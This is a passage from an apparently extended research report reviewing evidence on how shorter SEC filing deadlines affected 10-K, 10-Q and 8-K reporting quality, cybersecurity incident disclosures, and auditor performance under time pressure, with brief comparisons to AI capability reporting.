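Filing late is also costly, which gives companies a reason to submit a report before it is ready. Impink and colleagues looked at 2,793 notices of late filing and found that share prices fell by an average of 1.03% relative to similar companies over two days. For a company worth $500 million, that is a loss of about $5 million. The fall was 1.44% when managers gave no meaningful explanation. A company that files late can also lose, for at least a year, the use of a shorter form for selling new shares. Many companies will therefore find a way to meet a shorter deadline, and what they sacrifice to do it matters more than whether they meet it.

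### Did the accounts contain more errors?

In *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality*, Boland, Bronson and Hogan (2015) looked at when misstatements first entered companies' accounts. They reasoned that most misstatements caused by a new rule should first appear in the period just after it takes effect. Middle-sized companies became more likely to introduce a misstatement after their deadline fell from 90 to 75 days. The largest companies did not, either after the same cut or after their later cut from 75 to 60 days.

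After the internal-control audits began, misstatements became less common again at the middle-sized companies, and Boland and colleagues concluded that the loss of reliability was temporary. They separated the two rules by date, so the audits are unlikely to have caused the initial increase. The later improvement is harder to explain. Companies may have learned to work faster, or the shorter deadline may have kept causing errors while the new audits prevented about as many others. In that case, the harm was temporary only because the government added the audits.

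Restatements reveal only the errors that are later discovered, which creates a further uncertainty. A middle-sized company that introduced an error in 2003 had a good chance of discovering it a year later, during its first internal-control audit. Small companies had no such audit. Part of the apparent rise in misstatements could therefore come from better detection of errors that would have happened anyway. However, the largest companies faced the same new audits and showed no rise, so detection is less likely to explain the whole result.

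Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, examined whether accounts got worse at the companies whose auditors lost time. They used annual reports to measure the audit report lag, the number of days between the end of the financial year and the auditor's signature. A shorter filing deadline does not always shorten this lag. A company that used to get its auditor's signature on day 60 and file on day 88 can meet a 75-day deadline by finishing its report faster, without shortening the audit. If the signature used to come on day 85, the audit has to end at least ten days sooner.

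The quality of reported profits fell only where the audit had become shorter. The effect was stronger at the smaller accelerated filers than at the largest, and stronger after the first cut than after the second, as would be expected if lost audit time was the cause. Whether a deadline shortens the work itself or only the time between finishing it and publishing the report matters for AI evaluations too.

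Internal-control audits don't easily explain this pattern. Accelerated filers had to have them whether or not their audits of the accounts had become shorter, and the stronger effect followed the earlier deadline, which took effect before the new audits began. However, the companies whose audits became shorter were those that had been slow, perhaps because their accounts were complicated or their finance departments were weak. They might have struggled in those years anyway, and comparing them with faster companies can't entirely rule that out.

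Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, the senior accountants responsible for audits. The partners said that when time is short, auditors have trouble getting and checking difficult valuations, such as those of derivatives, pensions and goodwill (the amount a company paid for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets), and settling the corrections they want a client to make. These tasks tend to come late in an audit, and auditors can't always do them sooner because the figures may come from outside specialists. Thirty-two people are too few to show how common the problems were, but retired partners can be franker than those who still have clients, and their account gives a plausible reason for the statistical result.

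Impink and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Krishnan and Yang that found no consistent evidence of lower-quality reporting after the deadlines changed. This may conflict less than it seems with findings of harm, because if only some companies had to hurry, a study that averages over all of them could easily miss the damage.

In an invented example, 600 of 2,000 companies have to shorten their audits, and their rate of misstatement rises from 5% to 8%, while the other 1,400 stay at 5%. Two researchers could analyze these figures correctly and reach different conclusions. One who looks only at the 600 will probably notice the increase, because 3 percentage points is about twice the chance variation one would expect (a standard error of roughly 1.4 points). One who looks at the average across all 2,000 will probably report no clear effect, because the rate rises only from 5% to 5.9%, with a standard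 error of about 0.7 points.

Despite the largest companies' resources, their auditors had fewer days to spare before the deadline than auditors of middle-sized companies, even though they signed off sooner. *The impact of accelerated filing requirements on meeting audit report deadlines* found this in 7,129 annual observations from 2007 to 2013, when the largest companies had 60 days to file and middle-sized ones had 75. The authors took this as a sign that auditors of large companies were under more pressure. It isn't evidence that their audits were worse, and Boland and colleagues' results suggest that the move to 60 days did not add misstatements.

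Fast reporting can go with good management. *10-K Speed*, a doctoral dissertation, found that companies that filed their annual reports faster also forecast their own profits more accurately, and that companies that sped up over time improved their forecasts compared with those that didn't. A finance department with good systems can probably do both. These findings are a reason not to assume that a quick report is a bad one, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a deadline, because a company that speeds up because its systems have improved is in a different position from one that speeds up because a rule has changed.

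The studies partly support the 282 objectors' predictions. Some accounts did get worse, mainly at middle-sized companies and after the first cut. Any objectors who expected the same at the largest companies were wrong, and most companies kept filing on time. Quality fell only where audits became shorter, which is the best evidence of harm because it links the decline to the loss of working time.

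### What about quarterly reports?

Much less is known about the quarterly report, the 10-Q. The research on late filing and audit time covers annual reports. Its main measure, the time until the auditor signs, doesn't exist for a 10-Q, because an independent accountant reviews the report but doesn't audit it. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem out of line, without testing the underlying records as an auditor would.

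The SEC also cut the quarterly deadline by much less than the annual one. The 10-Q deadline fell from 45 days to 40, or 11%, while the 10-K deadline fell by 17% at first and eventually by a total of 33% for the largest companies. Most of the commenters who compared the two reports had thought the 10-Q would be harder to speed up, which is plausible because companies already had half as much time to file it. In one association's survey, 80% of respondents said they could meet a 35-day deadline more easily than a 30-day one. The SEC never imposed either deadline, so it is unknown how companies would have done under them.

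A researcher studying the five-day cut would have few reports to use. For a company with a December year-end, the first 10-Q under the 40-day deadline was due on May 10, 2004. Such a company had only three quarterly reports due between the cut and the end of the first financial year with an internal-control audit. A small rise in errors over three reports would be hard to detect, particularly because an accountant's review may miss errors that are found only in the year-end audit.

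The studies of annual reports don't show whether a shorter deadline does more or less damage to a quarterly report (10-Q) than to an annual one. The damage could be smaller, because a 10-Q has no audit to cut short and the annual audit gives a second chance to catch mistakes, or larger, because fewer people check a 10-Q before investors use it.

### Plans to relax the deadlines

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to loosen its reporting rules by letting companies file one interim report a year instead of three 10-Qs. The new report, Form 10-S, would cover the first half of the year and be due 40 or 45 days after that period ended, depending on the company's filer status, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. An independent accountant would review the report but not fully audit it, as with a 10-Q, the law firm Fenwick noted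 in *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule*. Companies that chose this option would report less often but have no more days to prepare each report.

The response to the SEC's plan for semiannual reporting was much larger than the response in 2002, and even more lopsided. An accounting professor at Ohio State University counted more than 170,000 original comment letters by August 8 and found that 99.5% of them opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The plan was still a proposal in late November, when four accounting professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of semiannual reporting and understated the harms.

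A second proposal, which the agency made on May 19, would change the deadlines themselves. It would raise the public float threshold for a large accelerated filer from $700 million to $2 billion, and a company would have to exceed it two years in a row, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). All other companies would become non-accelerated filers, which now have 90 days to file a 10-K. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* explains that they would get longer deadlines and would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. If the 90-day deadline stays, a company with a public float of $1 billion would gain 30 days.

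This would give middle-sized companies more time to report and remove their internal-control audit at the same time. Researchers would again have trouble separating the effects of the two changes, this time with both reversed. If the companies' accounts then got worse, losing the audit could be the cause, even if the extra time had helped.

The smallest companies might provide a better test. Under the same proposal, companies with total assets of $35 million or less would get another 30 days to file the 10-K and another five to file the 10-Q, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*. Most companies of that size probably don't need an auditor's opinion on their controls now, since Congress exempted non-accelerated filers in 2010. Their deadlines would therefore change without a change in the audit rules that apply to them, so a researcher could compare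 them with companies just above $35 million.

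## What did the four-day deadline for reporting company events do?

A company must file an 8-K within a few days of certain important events. That makes it the company report most like an AI capability report, which is due when a model comes out. In August 2004 the SEC shortened the deadline for most 8-Ks to four business days. Nearly all companies met it, and investors got some news sooner. But the reports that companies had to file sooner became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and investors disagreed more about what the news meant.

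### From 15 days to four

Under the old rules, companies had to file an 8-K for only nine kinds of event, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a large acquisition. They had five business days or 15 calendar days to file, depending on the event, and could leave most other news for the next quarterly or annual report. In June 2002 the SEC proposed to require an 8-K for 22 kinds of event and to cut the deadline to two business days, with two extra business days for any company that filed a notice.

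The final rule, the SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), gave companies more time. The SEC received about 85 comment letters, some requesting as many as ten business days, and settled on four with no extension. A company therefore normally has to report a Wednesday event by the following Tuesday. The rule also added eight kinds of event to the form, including signing or losing a major contract, moved two there from the quarterly and annual reports, and expanded two existing ones.

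The SEC also required less in each report than it had first proposed. It dropped a proposal that managers analyse how an event such as the loss of a major contract would affect the business. Commenters had objected, and the SEC agreed that the analysis could be hard to do in a few days and might be more complete alongside full accounts. It also dropped a plan to make companies attach the contract, partly because they would need time to request confidential treatment for sensitive terms. A company that decides to close a factory still has to report the decision within four business days. If it can't yet estimate the cost, it can leave the figure out and add it within four business days of estimating it.

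Some lawyers still expected the shorter deadline to lower the quality of the reports. A 2004 law journal article made this prediction because a company has to analyse a complicated transaction, decide whether it needs an 8-K, draft the report and have several people review it. Lerman and Livnat (2008) cite the prediction in *The New Form 8-K Disclosures*, a study of about 120,000 8-Ks from 2005 and 2006. Companies filed nearly 95% of them within four business days. An earlier study of 5,736 reports from 1993 had found about a quarter late, even though the deadlines were longer then.

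Companies filed a third of their on-time reports about events they had to report on the last day allowed. Many companies may have needed all four days, or they may have seen no reason to file sooner.

Most companies already filed quickly before the rule changed. Callen, Kaniel and Segal (2021), in *Filing Speed, Information Leakage, and Price Formation*, found that the average time between an event and its 8-K fell from 6 days in 1996 to 2.4 days in 2004, and that the new deadline had no discernible effect on the average. The largest percentage drop came in 2000, when the SEC banned companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. The four-day deadline therefore mainly affected the slower filings, so a study averaging all 8-Ks could easily miss any harm, as with annual reports.

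### Shorter reports with fewer numbers

In *Consequences of Prescribed Disclosure Timeliness*, published in *The Accounting Review* in 2022, Jessica Watkins, an accounting researcher at the University of Notre Dame, looked for harm among the slower filings. She sorted 8-Ks into those that the new deadline probably constrained and those that it probably didn't. For example, the deadline constrained a report that a company would otherwise have filed on the tenth day, but not one that it would have filed on the second day anyway. She then compared how the two groups changed after the new deadline took effect. The unconstrained reports help show what would have happened without the deadline, because they appeared in the same markets and under the same new laws but didn't have to come out sooner.

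She looked at two signs of trouble on the day a company filed: information asymmetry, where some investors know more than others, and disagreement among investors about what the news was worth. Researchers often measure information asymmetry by the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share, because dealers widen the gap to protect themselves from better-informed customers.

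Both increased for the constrained reports relative to the unconstrained ones. As an invented example, suppose the gap between dealers' prices had risen from 1.0% to 1.3% for constrained reports and from 1.0% to 1.1% for the others. Watkins's method would attribute the extra 0.2-percentage-point increase to the deadline. The same logic applies to any measure.

A good report should usually reduce both problems, since it gives everyone the same facts. Suppose a company loses its biggest customer. If the 8-K gives the contract's value as $40 million a year, or 8% of revenue, all investors can start from that figure. If it discloses only that the contract has ended, an analyst who follows the industry closely can make a decent estimate, but other investors will have to guess, and their guesses will differ.

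Watkins also found that the constrained 8-Ks became shorter and contained less quantitative information. These changes appeared to explain the increases in asymmetry and disagreement. This is her most useful evidence because it links the deadline to what companies wrote as well as to how investors reacted.

The reports could have become less detailed for reasons other than haste. On the fourth day, a company may not know how much a lost contract will cost it, however many people work on the question. If it publishes the figure a week later, investors get part of the news earlier than under the old deadline and the rest at about the same time. They may be better off overall, even though they disagreed more on filing day. Watkins measured the effects on the filing date, so her results can't show whether investors gained or lost over the following weeks.

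The rule that shortened the deadline also reduced what companies had to report about acquisitions. The SEC stopped asking buyers of assets what business the assets had been used in and whether that use would continue. Buyers had to explain how they had arrived at the price, or where the money came from, only if certain relationships were involved. Acquisitions had been subject to the 15-day deadline, so the new deadline probably constrained many of these reports. Some of the missing words and numbers may therefore be ones that the SEC no longer required.

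The reaction on filing day could also be stronger simply because the news was fresher. Callen and colleagues estimated that share prices reflected about 52% of an event's effect when the company filed two days later, and 82% when it filed seven days later. If an event changes the share price by 5%, 2.4 percentage points of that change are still to come when the company files after two days, but only 0.9 points when it files after seven. An earlier report therefore leaves investors with more to disagree about. Comparing constrained and unconstrained reports doesn't remove this problem, because only the constrained ones had to come out sooner.

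But fresher news can't explain why the reports became shorter, and Watkins found that the shortening accounted for the effects on investors. The SEC's lighter requirements could explain some of the shortening in reports on acquisitions. Companies short of time probably also left out things they would otherwise have included, though we can't tell from her results how often a few more days would have supplied the missing numbers.

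Investors seem to have needed more than the first report. Lerman and Livnat found that share prices kept drifting in the expected direction for up to 90 days after some kinds of 8-K. They also found that investors reacted more strongly to quarterly and annual reports once companies had to announce more events in advance. They had expected that the reaction might weaken, and thought investors may have used the later reports to work out what the earlier announcements meant. Both findings are consistent with first reports leaving a lot out, but investors can also be slow to react to complete information, and annual reports changed in other ways in those years.

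### The cost of waiting

A later deadline also has a drawback, because people inside a company know about the event while most investors don't. In *The 8-K Trading Gap*, Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015) studied 15,419 8-Ks where insiders had traded the company's shares between the event and the report. The sample covered almost 43,000 insider transactions from 2004 to 2014, according to Cydney Posner's summary of the study.

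The insiders' trades earned an average of 0.42% more than would normally be expected. When insiders bought shares on the open market, which they rarely do, they earned 1.63% in a few days, or $1,630 on a $100,000 purchase. Those buyers also correctly anticipated whether the 8-K would push the price up or down more often than not, and their success rate was almost certainly not due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues tried to separate the value of the information from insiders' skill at judging their own company's prospects. They ignored insiders' actual trades and looked at 8-Ks that announced new agreements with business partners, which are usually good news. Buying shares on the day of each agreement and selling them just before the announcement would have earned an average of 35.4 basis points. Prices were already rising before the public knew, so the information was valuable whoever traded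 on it. Insiders were also more likely to buy on the open market when their company was about to announce agreements with customers or suppliers.

This evidence shows that even a four-day delay is worth money to people who already know the news. It doesn't prove that the insiders broke the law, and Columbia Law School's *Public Company Insiders Regularly Profit by Trading on Information* notes that the study doesn't address that question.

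Large investors outside the company seem to benefit as well. Callen and colleagues matched 97,713 8-Ks with trading records from big institutions such as pension and mutual funds. The institutions traded unusually heavily from the day of the event, before the company filed. Some bought ahead of good news or sold ahead of bad news, then partly reversed the trade once the news was public, for an average profit of 1.9%. The researchers couldn't tell how the institutions had found out. This kind of trading was more common when companies took longer to file. It became less common after 2004, but the average filing time changed only slightly, so the new deadline may not explain all of the decline. Callen and colleagues question whether companies need as many as four days.

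Small investors mostly learn the news later than professional investors do. *Who Pays Attention to SEC Form 8-K?* (Ben-Rephael, Da and colleagues, 2021) found that professional investors' attention to a company on Bloomberg terminals rises both on the day of the event and on the day of the 8-K. Ordinary news coverage tends to be higher on the day of the 8-K, and that coverage appears to be what attracts small investors.

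Companies also tend to take longer to report bad news. Lerman and Livnat found that companies reported good news faster, and the study of 1993 reports found that companies with bad news were more likely to miss the deadline. A longer deadline would therefore probably delay the reports that investors most need, including some that a company could have finished sooner.

### Acquisitions: notice first, accounts later

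For some events, the SEC can get both speed and detail by letting companies report in stages. When one company buys another, the buyer typically files one 8-K when it signs a major agreement and another when the purchase is complete. Each is due within four business days. The second report covers basic facts the buyer already has, such as the date, the assets, the seller and the price.

If the acquisition is large enough, the buyer must also give investors the acquired company's accounts. It can file them up to 71 calendar days after the first report on the completed purchase was due, according to Mondaq's *Accelerated and Expanded Form 8-K Disclosure*. For a purchase completed on Wednesday, March 4, 2026, the first report was due on March 10 and the accounts by May 20, eleven weeks after the purchase.

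The long second deadline makes sense because the acquired company's accounts may not exist in the required form. The company may have been private and had no need to prepare accounts for public investors, so auditors may have to go through its records for the first time. The buyer can start some of this work before the purchase is complete, but it has to rely on the other company's staff and books. There would be no point in making investors wait eleven weeks to hear about the purchase or in demanding the audited accounts within four days.

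The second report has a set date and set contents, so the buyer can't publish a vague notice and then decide when to add more. Europe's Code of Practice works similarly for AI companies that send an interim report first. But a two-stage rule only improves the full report if companies use the extra weeks well. The research on 8-K deadlines doesn't show how much better the accounts are than they would be with, say, a 40-day limit.

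### Cyberattacks: report first, amend later

For cyberattacks, companies have to report before they know everything and add the missing details later. Larger public companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05, a new part of the 8-K, since December 18, 2023, and smaller ones since June 15, 2024. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The report has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the attack and its actual or likely effect on the company, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*.

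The four business days start when the company decides that the attack is material, not when it discovers the attack. It has to decide without unreasonable delay, but it can take some time to investigate. A company that finds an intruder on March 2 and decides on March 20 that the damage is material would have until March 26 to report it.

If the company doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it files anyway and amends the report later. The amendment is due within four business days of when the company works out the missing information or the information becomes available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). Unlike the accounts of an acquired business, the amendment has no fixed due date, because nobody can know in advance how long an investigation will take.

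The first reports under this rule were generally short on detail. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported incidents quickly in 2024 but disclosed little more than the bare minimum. *Lessons Learned* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, counted 26 companies that had reported an incident under Item 1.05. Only seven of them identified a material effect on the company in their first report, and another two did so in an amendment.

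The deadline isn't the only likely reason that few first reports identified a material effect. In the early months, some companies used Item 1.05, which is meant for material incidents, to report attacks that they hadn't judged to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such attacks under Item 8.01, a general section for other events. Six companies had used Item 8.01 for a cyberattack earlier that year, and 28 did in the rest of the year. Of the seven first reports that identified a material effect, five came after the official's statement. The deadline didn't change, so clearer instructions about what belonged under Item 1.05 probably helped more than extra time could have.

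The voluntary route remains more popular. By May 2026, 29 companies had reported an attack under Item 1.05 and 50 had reported one voluntarily under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026), which summarises an update from Debevoise. Most of the companies that reported voluntarily never decided that the attack was material. They may have been unusually open about minor attacks. But a company may also prefer Item 8.01 because it has no four-day deadline, and the company itself decides whether an attack is material.

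Both routes let a company change its mind. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a company that sells SEC filing data, gives two examples from 2026. Upbound Group reported incidents under Item 8.01, said they were not material on the facts it had, and promised to reassess. River Financial reported an attack under Item 1.05 on June 25 and then amended the report three times. Its investors got an early warning and several updates, as the rule intends, but anyone who read only the first report would have missed whatever the company learned later.

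Item 1.05 has always had the same deadline, so nobody can compare its first reports with similar ones written with more time. The amendments give a rough idea of how much more time would help. If all 26 companies in Debevoise's count had waited until they had the information in their amendments, nine would have identified a material effect in their first report instead of seven. Some of the other 17 probably suffered no material effect, and some may have kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, which a later deadline wouldn't change. The count leaves out other things that amendments can add, such as how many customers' records the attackers took, so it probably understates what companies learned after they first filed.

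## What do auditors give up when time is short?

Lambert and colleagues found that after the SEC shortened the deadline for annual reports, reported profits became less reliable at companies whose auditors lost working time. That result doesn't show what the auditors stopped doing. Surveys and experiments suggest that hurried auditors finish the work a reviewer can easily check and cut back on work that needs judgement. Evidence from real audits also links time pressure to worse accounts, but it is harder to interpret because companies with messy accounts tend to finish late anyway.

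### Too few hours or too few days

Auditors can run short of time because their firm budgets too few paid hours for the work or because the work is due too soon. *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure* (Margheim, Kelley and Pattison, 2005) reports an experiment that separated these two causes. It described a software company whose audit normally takes one senior and one junior auditor four weeks. In one version, the client had negotiated a 20% lower fee, so the firm cut the budgeted hours by about 20%. In another, the client was in merger talks and needed its accounts early, which shortened the time before the due date by about 20%. A third version had both cuts and a fourth had neither.

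Suppose the two auditors normally work 40 hours a week each, or 320 hours over four weeks. The smaller budget pays for only 256 hours, but they still have four weeks, so they could work the other 64 hours in the evenings without reporting them. With the earlier deadline, they have all 320 paid hours but only 16 working days, so each would have to work ten hours a day to use them all.

Some researchers think deadlines threaten audit quality more than budgets do. According to a review by Pietsch and Messier (2017), *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, Bennett and Hatfield (2017) point out in *Do approaching deadlines influence auditors' materiality assessments?* that a firm can adjust a budget but usually can't move a deadline. Missing a deadline can also hurt the client and its investors, while going over budget mostly hurts the audit firm. A thin audit is usually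 harder to notice than a missed deadline. Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, notes that people rarely discover failed audits and that inspectors check only a small fraction of audits each year. An auditor who must either file late or do less work therefore has a good reason to do less.

In a survey by Kelly, Margheim and Pattison, *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, senior auditors said they faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. But both seniors and juniors thought tight budgets harmed audit quality more than tight deadlines did. If they are right, moving a deadline would leave much of the problem in place, because it wouldn't increase the hours budgeted for the work.

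### What auditors admit to

Margheim and colleagues sent their stories to 460 auditors, and 135 replied. Each respondent read one version of the story and estimated the chance that its auditors would take various shortcuts at least once. People may answer more honestly about imaginary colleagues than about themselves. The table shows what senior auditors expected of the senior auditor in the story.

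| Expected behaviour | Neither cut | Earlier deadline | Fewer hours | Both cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs off a step before finishing it | 24% | 38% | 36% | 44% |
| Reviews documents superficially | 26% | 47% | 50% | 60% |
| Does less work than is reasonable | 27% | 45% | 60% | 50% |
| Accepts a weak explanation from the client | 23% | 48% | 55% | 61% |
| Leaves hours unreported | 42% | 31% | 68% | 52% |
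| Makes a careless mistake | 23% | 45% | 48% | 54% |

Only 13 to 19 seniors read each version, so the individual figures are rough. The earlier deadline had a statistically significant effect on two of the study's six deliberate shortcuts, superficial reviews and weak explanations, while the smaller budget had a significant effect on five. For the junior auditor in the story, each pressure affected five of the six. Seniors put the chance that the senior auditor would be highly effective at 87% with neither pressure, about 75% with either one and 48% with both.

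Auditors may take shortcuts most often when a target is only just within reach. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) found, using data from practising auditors, that misconduct rose sharply as budgets came to look unattainable. An earlier study by Kelley and Margheim found the same rise, then a steep fall once auditors considered the budget impossible, according to *Do Auditors' Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines?* (Bennett, 2012), the dissertation behind the 2017 article. Auditors may see no point in cutting corners to meet a budget they will miss anyway.

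The paperwork may not show what auditors gave up. Bennett quotes an experienced auditor who wrote that people who rush at the end of an audit do what they have time for and then "retro-justify the decision by fudging the documentation".

### What hurried auditors drop in experiments

In an experiment by McDaniel (1990), *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, junior auditors checked a company's inventory under one of four time limits, ranging from 45 to 75 minutes. Bennett reports that the auditors with less time worked more efficiently, but they processed the evidence less accurately and their samples were less adequate. Auditors who had a detailed list of steps agreed with one another more than those who had looser instructions, but this advantage became less certain under the tighter limits.

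The instructions also affected what the auditors left out. Mocadlo describes related work from 1988 in which McDaniel found that hurried auditors with a detailed list skipped some steps entirely and finished the others. Those with looser instructions were more likely to do part of everything and finish nothing. A reviewer can spot a skipped step much more easily than a half-finished one.

Hurried auditors can also count errors correctly but miss what the errors mean. Braun (2000), in *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects*, gave auditors the main task of collecting evidence on how often the accounts were wrong. The errors also had features that hinted at fraud. Under time pressure, the auditors concentrated on the main task and paid less attention to those hints. In a hypothetical case, an auditor finds small errors in eight invoices. The same manager approved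 all eight, and each invoice was just below the amount that needs a second signature. That pattern should worry the auditor even if the errors add up to too little to matter, but an auditor in a hurry may record the total and move on.

In other experiments, auditors did less testing. Pietsch and Messier cite a 2000 study by Asare, Trompeter and Wright in which time pressure reduced the extent and depth of testing but not its breadth. They also cite Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), who found that auditors under pressure failed to test every item in a sample, but only when the risk of an error in the accounts was low. That is a fairly sensible way to save time if the auditors have judged the risk correctly. However, Bennett points out that the effect of risk appeared in only one of the two audit situations that Coram and colleagues described to participants.

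Mocadlo tested directly whether work that needs judgement suffers most. He gave experienced auditors two tasks with a single time limit for both, and let them choose which to do first. One task was to verify that the company had recorded its sales correctly, which an auditor either does or doesn't do. The other was to assess an estimate in the accounts. An auditor can satisfy the wording of those instructions with little thought, for example by comparing this year's estimate only with last year's.

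Most auditors started with the sales records, and a tighter time limit lowered their performance on the estimate but not on the records. Among those who started with the estimate, a tighter limit lowered performance on both tasks about equally. Starting with the hard task might therefore protect it, but the auditors chose their own order, and those who started with the estimate may have differed in other ways.

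Telling the auditors that the estimate was risky didn't improve their work on it. This differs from Coram and colleagues' result, perhaps because auditors know when they have skipped an item in a sample but may not notice when they have thought less carefully about an estimate.

### How serious does a flaw look near the deadline?

Bennett studied whether a deadline changes how senior auditors (managers and partners) judge a problem they have already found. In his scenario, a company was supposed to check the credit of every new customer, but the auditors found no record of a check for 3 of the 30 customers they tested. If this was a serious weakness and the company didn't fix it by the end of the year, the auditors would have to publish a negative opinion on its internal controls.

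Some participants read that it was October, with 12 weeks left. Others read that it was December, with four weeks left, or January, when it was too late to fix anything. Bennett also varied whether the auditor or the client had delayed the testing. Participants then rated the problem from 1 (immaterial) to 9 (material).

| Who caused the delay | October | December | January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 5.35 | 4.31 | 6.00 |
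| Client | 5.87 | 6.38 | 7.02 |

When the auditors had caused the delay, they judged the same problem less serious in December than in October, and more serious again in January, after the deadline had passed. Their judgments didn't dip this way when the client had caused the delay. Each group had only about 20 people, and the fall from October to December could be due to chance, but the rise from December to January is much clearer. Perhaps auditors who had caused the delay didn't want to see a serious problem when there was barely time to fix it.

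Participants also said how many customers they would test after the company had fixed the problem, and how many failures they would accept. On average, those who had caused the delay wanted to test about 15 customers and accept a failure rate of 14%, while the others wanted to test about 24 and accept 9%. If the company still missed the check for a fifth of its customers, an auditor who tested 24 and accepted two failures would have about an 11% chance of wrongly approving the repair, compared with about 45% for one who tested 14 and accepted two.

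The deadline had a weaker effect on these choices. It barely changed the number of customers participants wanted to test. The acceptable failure rate rose from 9% in October to 13% in December, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

### When a little pressure helps

Some time pressure can improve people's work. Many psychologists think performance follows an inverted U, rising as pressure increases from low to moderate and falling as it becomes high. As Pietsch and Messier explain the theory, moderate pressure motivates people to concentrate and to ignore unimportant information. High pressure also makes them anxious. Worry distracts them from the task, and they start to ignore information that matters.

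Several accounting experiments fit the rising part of the curve. In a 1997 experiment by Glover, time pressure made auditors less likely to let irrelevant details weaken their judgement, and it did not make their work less effective. Bennett describes a 1995 study by Spilker, who gave people either 25 or 11 minutes to pick out the key words for a tax problem. Experienced tax professionals found more of them in the shorter time. Perry (2015) also found that time pressure improved audit judgement, though a heavy workload did not.

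Time pressure also seems to harm complex work more than simple work. Bowrin and King (2010) gave 63 accountants one simple task and one more complex task. According to Mocadlo's summary, a shorter time limit lowered performance on the complex task and did not change it on the simple one. Time pressure doesn't always change behaviour. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, most of the 67 accounting students reported a doubtful issue to their superiors whether or not they were in a hurry.

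The inverted U could explain why McDaniel's auditors did worse with less time while Spilker's tax professionals did better. But it can explain almost any pair of results unless researchers say in advance where performance peaks. Nobody can tell from these experiments whether more time pressure would improve or worsen a real audit with two weeks left.

Mocadlo cites Low and Tan (2011), who found that auditors also did better when they knew beforehand that time would be short, especially if someone told them to plan other ways of doing the work. Many experiments surprise people with a time limit, whereas real auditors know the filing date months ahead, so a regular deadline may do less harm than the time limits in those experiments.

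### Do audits that finish near the deadline contain more errors?

Hansen, Glover and Seidel compared audits signed more than a week before the filing deadline with those signed near the deadline, on it or slightly after it. The later audits were more often followed by restatements and by letters in which SEC staff questioned the company's accounting or disclosures.

This doesn't prove that the deadline caused the errors. Suppose that 800 companies have orderly accounts and 200 have messy ones. Material errors occur at 5% of the orderly companies and 15% of the messy ones, however much time the auditors have. Messy accounts take longer to audit, so auditors sign 60% of them in the last week before the deadline, compared with 10% of the orderly ones. Of the 200 audits signed in that week, 22 (11%) contain errors. Of the 800 signed earlier, 48 (6%) do. The error rate is almost twice as high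 for the late audits, even though the deadline caused none of the errors.

Hansen and colleagues found that when the auditor was one of the largest firms, the link with poor quality was weaker for audits that ended after the extended deadline, but persisted for those that ended on the original deadline or during the extension. This is hard to explain by messy accounts alone, which should make the very latest audits look worst. Auditors who have already missed the last deadline have less reason to hurry, which also fits the stricter ratings that Bennett's participants gave in January.

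Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor tried to remove the effect of messy accounts statistically. They predicted how long each audit should take from the company's complexity, risk, internal controls and other features. They then sorted the audits into six groups by how much longer or shorter they took than predicted, according to Audit Analytics' *Are Lengthy Audit Report Lags a Warning Signal?* In the group with the shortest audits relative to the prediction, which took 51 days on average, 6.69% of companies later restated their accounts. The share fell until the third group, at 63 days, and then rose to 10.60% in the last, at 80 days.

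The researchers thought time pressure was the most likely reason for the rise. To test this, they looked at how each company's unexpected delay had changed since its previous audit, and whether it filed in the last five days before its deadline. Both tests supported their explanation. Comparing a company with itself controls for anything about it that stays the same, such as a complicated business, but it can't rule out a new problem, such as the chief accountant leaving, that could cause both a late audit and an error.

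Filing in the last five days before the deadline is also a crude sign of pressure. Audit Analytics found that 65% of the largest companies with a December year-end filed their 2014 reports in that window. Many of them were probably not in trouble and simply used the time they had.

### Too many audits at once

Another way around the problem is to study pressure that has little to do with how messy a company's accounts are. Most US public companies end their financial year in December, so their auditors are busiest in the following months. López and Peters studied 8,384 annual observations from 2006 to 2009 in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (2012). Companies audited in the busy season had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to meet or just beat certain profit targets, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures. Both patterns were stronger when more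 of the auditor's clients had the same year-end.

The study largely avoids the problem with late audits, because a company's year-end doesn't depend on the state of that year's accounts. But December companies may differ from others in industry or size. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* addresses this by following companies that moved their year-end into or out of their auditor's busy period. Those that moved to a quieter time paid lower fees, but audit quality didn't change. This is good evidence against a large busy-season effect on quality, though companies that change their year-end are unusual and may be making other changes at the same time.

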